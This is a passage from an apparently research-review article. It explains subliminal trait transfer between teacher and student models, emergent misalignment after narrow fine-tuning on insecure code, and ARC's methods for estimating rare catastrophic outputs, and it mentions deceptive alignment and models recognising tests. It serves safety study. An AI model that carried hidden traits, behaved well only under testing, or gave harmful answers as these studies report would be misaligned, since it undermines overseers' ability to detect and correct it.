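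In this network, then, transfer depends on matching output layers rather than identical hidden weights. The M Mᵀ argument doesn't cover networks with different hidden weights, because their tables also differ and the product of two different tables need not favor the right answer. In Brockers and colleagues' explanation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's hidden activations along the directions that the auxiliary outputs depend on, and some of the information about digits lies along those directions.

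The second prediction is that transfer should be weak when there are few auxiliary outputs, because M Mᵀ can act in at most m independent directions. Accuracy rose sharply between one and ten auxiliary outputs, then leveled off at about 83%. *zroe1's Shortform* found a similar limit inside a student, where the number of strong new directions in the last hidden layer roughly equaled the number of auxiliary outputs.

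The third prediction is that noise works better than structured inputs, and it did work better than real digit images. Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to the kernel between structured inputs and the task data being close to zero, but that explanation is hard to accept for digits. With one hidden layer, M contains the factor x·u, which is usually larger for two digit images than for a digit image and random noise. A more plausible reason is that noise covers many more directions.

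*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) reports the most demanding test of the linear account in small networks. The predictor is the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total weight change, which a researcher can compute before training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise, its rank correlation with the student's final accuracy was 0.95. For noise made only of fine detail, which Madl had expected to transfer poorly, the predicted accuracy was 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%. The linear approximation became less accurate as the teacher trained for longer.

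### Does the effect survive at infinite width?

Li and colleagues kept the width fixed, so their tests don't show whether subliminal learning occurs in the infinite-width limit. The following estimate is an unpublished derivation for a simple case.

Take one hidden layer of n neurons under the 1/√n rule. Neuron i has an outgoing weight aᵢ to a class output and bᵢ to an auxiliary output, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The two outputs share only the incoming weights wᵢ, so the kernel between them is

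M = (1/n) Σ aᵢ bᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·u) (x·u).

The products aᵢbᵢ mostly cancel, so M shrinks like 1/√n. For a single output, aᵢ² replaces aᵢbᵢ and the kernel does not shrink. Each diagonal entry of M Mᵀ adds up m squares of size 1/n, so the transfer is of order

m/n = auxiliary outputs / width.

This holds for a fixed number of digit images, noise images and training steps. With ten auxiliary outputs, the ratio is 0.04 at a width of 256 and 0.001 at a width of 10,000. In the strict NTK limit, the student learns nothing about digits. The 1/n rule does not restore the effect in this network. The teacher's hidden features change, but independently of the b's, which the teacher never trains, so its auxiliary outputs still change by only about 1/√n.

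Brockers and colleagues obtain the same ratio for students with different hidden weights, since m random directions capture about a fraction m/n of the class signal. With ten auxiliary outputs, the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed as they widened the last hidden layer. This is only limited confirmation, because most of the collapse came from the student's auxiliary output layer drifting away from the teacher's. Freezing that layer made the decline much slower, though some decline remained even with both output layers frozen.

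These experiments do not cleanly test the m/n estimate, because they used Adam with one learning rate for all widths, which is not the NTK rule, and measured accuracy. Even a small change in the class outputs can produce high accuracy if it exceeds the random initial differences between them, but a change smaller than those differences may not raise accuracy at all. A better test would widen the network under the NTK rule, freeze the output layers and measure the change in the class outputs directly.

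The estimate does not apply to language models. Their vocabulary is usually larger than their width, so m/n is not small, and Li and colleagues argue that the bottleneck disappears. Pretraining also makes the output weights of different tokens depend on one another. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen students to match the teacher's last hidden layer at only k of its 3,584 positions. With k between 2 and 5, the students still named the cat in 50% to 63% of their answers. Independent random directions would capture at most 0.14% of the signal, so the preference must occupy a few directions that many positions share.

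### Rival explanations in language models

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* attributes the effect to token entanglement. Because a language model's vocabulary exceeds its width, it cannot give every token an independent output direction. Making "owl" more likely therefore makes certain numbers more likely, and training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely.

Madl tested a version of this by excluding a chosen word from the student's training loss. In Pythia-410M, the word's probability still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. When Madl made the word's output weights perpendicular to those of its closest neighbors, the probability fell below 0.001, while random edits of the same size had no effect. In a test with number lists, the same edit again removed the transfer, but the probability had reached only about 0.017 before the edit, so entanglement may play a minor part in the original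 experiment.

Another account, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, emphasizes divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. According to Brockers and colleagues, about 5% of tokens carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues instead that the hidden instruction acts like a single vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. But the corresponding test failed in the digit classifier, where training only the added constants left accuracy near 10%. In *Beyond Owls*, the best such vector raised letter-counting accuracy to only 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the student.

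These accounts mostly fit within the kernel formula. Divergence tokens are the positions where the error G depends on the teacher's preference. Entanglement could explain why the kernel between a number and an animal is large, and a steering vector describes the resulting change. Madl similarly treats these accounts as claims about which part of the model carries the trait in a given experiment. Because the formula holds for any small step, it can't show which account is right.

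The guarantee concerns the teacher's overall objective, so it allows some unintended traits to grow faster than the intended one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports such cases, where a student could pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

A result by Feng and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, tuning the learning rate for each method. A fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose to 256. Malladi and colleagues' argument implies that LoRA should have nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. That approximation is noisy at rank 1, but noise alone would not explain a steady fall with rank.

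Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the weights favors simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit its numbers. Penalizing weight changes also strengthened transfer in high-rank adapters, as did using more distinct training examples. But full fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, the method closest to the theorem's assumptions.

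### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Jan Betley and coworkers discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, even ones as ordinary as "I am bored". Later studies produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice.

Narrow fine-tuning harms a model's answers to some questions more than others. In one example from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. The study tested whether the model's state before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterward. The team used LoRA to fine-tune their main models, two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They made predictions for 320 questions about harmful behavior and 1,414 ordinary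 user questions, and other language models scored 50 or 100 answers to each.

Zhang's team recorded the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning and measured how strongly they pointed along 150 reference directions, which were randomly chosen activations. On questions left out of the fit, a linear regression on the squares of these 150 numbers explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. Activations from the pretrained model predicted the scores as well as those from its instruction-tuned version.

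Under a linear account, we would expect some such relationship, because part of the kernel depends directly on the activations. But the study did not compute a kernel between training examples and test questions. The regression was fitted to the misaligned model's scores on other questions, so a developer could not have used it as a warning before fine-tuning. It also predicted final scores rather than changes in scores. Some questions may get worse answers from any model, and scores before and after narrow training were modestly correlated, at about 0.3 on the two larger question sets.

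Another of the study's measurements is closer to what a kernel predicts. Fine-tuning shifted the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar for test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. This is a correlation in the model's internal activations, so it does not show that a fixed kernel determines the harmful answers.

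Evidence is mixed on whether misalignment emerges gradually or abruptly during training. In most of their runs, Zhang and colleagues found that it grew smoothly as the training loss fell, roughly with the logarithm of the loss. Edward Turner and coworkers, who created several of the narrow datasets, reported an abrupt transition in 2025. The weights of a rank-1 adapter changed direction sharply over a short stretch of training, and misalignment emerged at about the same time.

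Behavior can change suddenly even when training is linear. If the difference between the logits of a harmful and a harmless answer rises steadily from −5 to 5, the harmful answer's probability rises from 12% to 88% in the middle two fifths of the run. A sharp turn in the weights is stronger evidence against a fixed kernel, though it may partly reflect the adapter, whose effect is not linear in its own weights.

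Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experiment. No infinite-width theory predicted it, and kernel arguments have so far only partly explained it. Any link between insecure code and bad medical advice comes from pretraining, so researchers would have to measure that link in the particular model. Before fine-tuning, they would need to compute the pretrained model's kernel between the narrow set of fine-tuning examples and a wide range of questions, then use it to forecast which answers will become harmful.

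## Can wide-network theory estimate the chance of rare, dangerous outputs?

A developer who could forecast which answers fine-tuning will make harmful would still not know how often the finished model gives them. A test on N random inputs will probably miss a failure much rarer than 1 in N. For such a rare failure, the failure rate in the test is also a very poor estimate of the true probability p. Its typical relative error is 1/√(pN). For p = 1/(100N), that is 1,000%, ten times the error from simply guessing zero.

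The failure rate can also change after testing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request combines three unusual features, which happens once in ten million requests. If a popular app starts sending such requests routinely, the failure becomes common even though the model has not changed.

For wide networks with random weights, researchers can now use the weights to estimate the probability of some rare outputs far more accurately than by sampling. Making such estimates for trained networks is much harder.

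### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants to use a model's internal structure to calculate the probability that the model produces a catastrophic output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers would use this probability. A second AI system, the catastrophe detector, labels each output as catastrophic or not. Developers search for the kinds of input on which catastrophes are most likely, and train the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Both steps require estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which is very slow to do by sampling if catastrophes are rare.

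ARC gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. This shortcut depends on independence. If the three conditions had a common cause, the true probability could be close to one in a million.

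### The first step by hand

ARC's main method is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed it for plain fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The method approximates each layer's activations by a bell curve and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it. It uses cumulants, as does Hanin's analysis of random networks. The first cumulant is the mean, the second gives variances and covariances, and the third measures lopsidedness and is zero for a bell curve.

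Take a first-layer neuron with two incoming weights, 0.6 and 0.8, and let the inputs be independent draws from a standard bell curve. The neuron's input sum is exactly bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, so the neuron's output has

mean = 1/√(2π) = 0.399
variance = 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341
third cumulant = 0.326.

This output's distribution is far from a bell curve. Its skewness, the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, is 1.64. But suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 256 independent outputs of this kind, each with weight 1/16. The variance of the sum is again 0.341, while the third cumulant is 256 × 0.326/16³ = 0.020. The skewness s falls to 0.10, so a bell curve is a good first approximation to the sum.

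The small remaining skewness matters most for rare events. To lowest order, the chance that the sum exceeds its mean by t standard deviations is

bell-curve tail beyond t + (s/6)(t² − 1) × height of the bell curve at t.

| Chance of exceeding the mean by | Bell curve only | With third cumulant | Accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00135 | 0.00196 | 0.00199 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.29 in a million | 0.90 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

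Including the third cumulant removes nearly all of the bell curve's error at three standard deviations. At five standard deviations, it triples the estimated probability, but the estimate is still too low. Estimates further into the tail require more cumulants.

The full algorithm repeats these steps for every layer. At a weight matrix W, it multiplies the means by W, replaces the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ, and multiplies the third cumulants by W once along each of their three indices. At an activation function, it expands the function for each neuron in polynomials suited to a bell curve with that neuron's current mean and variance. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls like 1/n^K as the width n grows.

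This rate depends on separately calculating the terms that involve a neuron's variance, which earlier versions did not do. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, so a few terms of the expansion are enough. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues handle it separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as networks widened.

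### One network or an average over networks

The 1/width expansions of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin fix an input and average over random networks. Cumulant propagation instead takes the weights of one given network and averages over inputs. In the example, the mean of a second-layer neuron's input sum is 0.399 times the sum of its incoming weights. This mean averages to zero over random networks because positive and negative weights are equally likely. It might be 0.5 in one network and −0.3 in another, and the algorithm calculates the value for the given network.

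A developer needs to know how often this particular model will fail. Wu and colleagues' theory uses random weights only to explain why low-order cumulants are usually enough. Their guarantee therefore holds on average over networks, and the algorithm could be badly wrong about an unusual one.

### How it compares with sampling

To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network. Each run takes about n² operations per layer, where n is the width, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reduces this to order n/ε². The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the width grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

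They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, which the proof does not cover. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions matched sampling's accuracy with fewer than a hundredth of the operations in some cases. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold.

To test rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is a probability. Cumulant propagation up to third order used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%, compared with the 1,000% expected from that many samples. It remained better than the alternatives they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. For rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

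One alternative estimated the mean and variance from samples and assumed a bell curve. It did worse mainly because it ignored the higher cumulants, as in the table above. The comparison did not include importance sampling, which concentrates samples where the rare event is more likely, so it does not show that cumulant propagation beats the best sampling methods for rare events.

The algorithm uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but on current hardware it was faster only in networks with two hidden layers and often slower in deeper ones. Wu and colleagues blame inefficient code, which better programming could fix.

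Depth is a more basic problem. They conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers of width n, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling's relative error, by contrast, does not depend on depth. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the fourth-order version already did worse than sampling.

The algorithm also needs a formula for the input distribution. Such formulas exist for some games and simulations, but chatbot developers have only examples of what users type.

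### A public test at greater depth

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, to estimate the mean activation of every neuron in the last layer of a random ReLU network. In the two main phases, the score was the mean squared error times the fraction of the computing budget used, with any fraction below a tenth counted as a tenth.

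| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Budget, in runs of the network | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

The best methods in the first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes why Pepper's sampling-free entry lost. The entry combined cumulants with learned corrections and had a mean squared error of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A refined form of sampling with evenly spread inputs reached 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ with the same number of operations.

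When Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, well below that of sampling. The single-layer formulas were therefore good enough. The difficulty was keeping the tracked quantities accurate through 32 layers, and tracking all third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the budget.

Other entrants had similar results. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that plain sampling beat its analytic estimator by a factor of 4.4. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of published entries, describes a new cumulant method that cut the error of ARC's third-order version by 77%, but still had about eight times the error of the refined sampling.

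The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to give cumulant methods a better chance. If the error of the third-order method scales like (L/n)³, this change divides the error by 512. Cumulant methods then beat sampling, reversing the first phase's result. In September, *Everything we tried*, by an entrant known as 504aldo, reported a score about 200 times better than pure sampling. ARC's unmodified algorithm would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7, so 504aldo compressed the third cumulants and approximated part of the fourth from the covariances. The code, which the AI model Claude wrote under 504aldo's direction, used about a quarter of the budget. The leading entries were more accurate and used even less of the budget.

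These scores come from a public leaderboard, but the prizes depend on a rerun with new networks. Even so, a reversal this large is good evidence that the ratio of depth to width determines when cumulant methods work on random networks. The contest measured average activations, so its results are weaker evidence about rare events.

### Why training breaks the bell curve

With random weights, individual neurons' deviations from a bell curve mostly cancel. In the hand calculation, all 256 weights were positive. If their signs were independent and random instead, the typical size of the sum's skewness would be about 0.006 rather than 0.10. Training can give the weights matching signs. It can also concentrate most of the weight on one neuron, which keeps the skewness near 1.64. Feature learning usually moves activations away from a bell curve, as it did in the image classifiers of Vyas and colleagues.

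Training can also create connections that low-order cumulants miss completely. Suppose A and B are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network computes C = A × B. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero, and the connection first appears in the third cumulant. If C is instead the product of ten such variables, it first appears in a cumulant of order eleven. An algorithm that stops at order four would treat all eleven variables as independent, so it could be badly wrong about an output that depends on this combination.

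Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the loss and gradient descent to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that the estimates are reliable only for random weights. Another is that their errors are systematic and can build up over many steps, while sampling errors tend to average out.

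ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the overall plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. For the inductive step, ARC proposes to give the algorithm "advice", which is extra information about which higher-order deviations matter. A second procedure would update the advice after every gradient step. In one version, the advice describes a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The algorithm would then handle only the remaining randomness the way it handles a random network. ARC doubts that this version works exactly as stated.

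The plan depends on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs from its structure, at least as accurately as sampling would in the same time. The explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a stronger version of the conjecture says that a developer can build it during training, using no more computation than the training itself. ARC has no formal definition of an estimate based on structure, and it supports the principle with the intuition that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause that an explanation could describe.

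If the plan succeeded, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe, even one that never occurred in training. ARC hopes this would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. It also argues that a very capable model may recognize test scenarios, which would make behavioral tests unreliable however many samples they used.

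Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2025 ARC reported partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the largest cumulants may not be low-order. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models, including one with 432 parameters. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger models in the collection a major breakthrough. When it launched the contest, ARC described the problem as hard "even for tiny models".

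ARC's earlier work on rare outputs used trained language models, but with simpler methods, such as fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating its tail. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for dangerous inputs more effectively, did better still, so the best results on trained models did not come from wide-network theory.

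### Random networks as a baseline for coincidences

Wide-network theory has also contributed to a related ARC conjecture about whether explanations exist, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns properties that a random system would almost never have. The conjecture is that whenever a system has such a property, some short piece of advice lets a fast checker recognize the system as unusual. The checker must reject nearly all random systems, whatever advice it receives. ARC first stated the conjecture for random logic circuits.

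To apply the computational no-coincidence conjecture to neural networks, researchers need a kind of random network in which a striking pattern would be a coincidence. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson studied such networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). They showed that a wide random network, with suitable settings, gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU does not.

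The earlier calculation shows why. Two perpendicular inputs give a ReLU neuron independent input sums, but both outputs have a mean of 0.399. On a scale where identical activations score 1, the similarity between the two inputs' activations is therefore 0.399²/0.5 = 0.32 after one layer, and it rises further with depth. Subtracting 0.399 from every output brings the similarity back to zero.

Suppose a network gives a positive output on all of 1,000 very different inputs. If the outputs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. But in a deep ReLU network, the outputs on different inputs can be so similar that they often share a sign, so the same result may be due to chance.

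This result concerns an average over random networks, so it cannot give the failure rate of a particular model. Researchers could test the conjecture in this setting, but the result does not prove it. Even a proof would only guarantee that advice exists, and developers would still have to find it.
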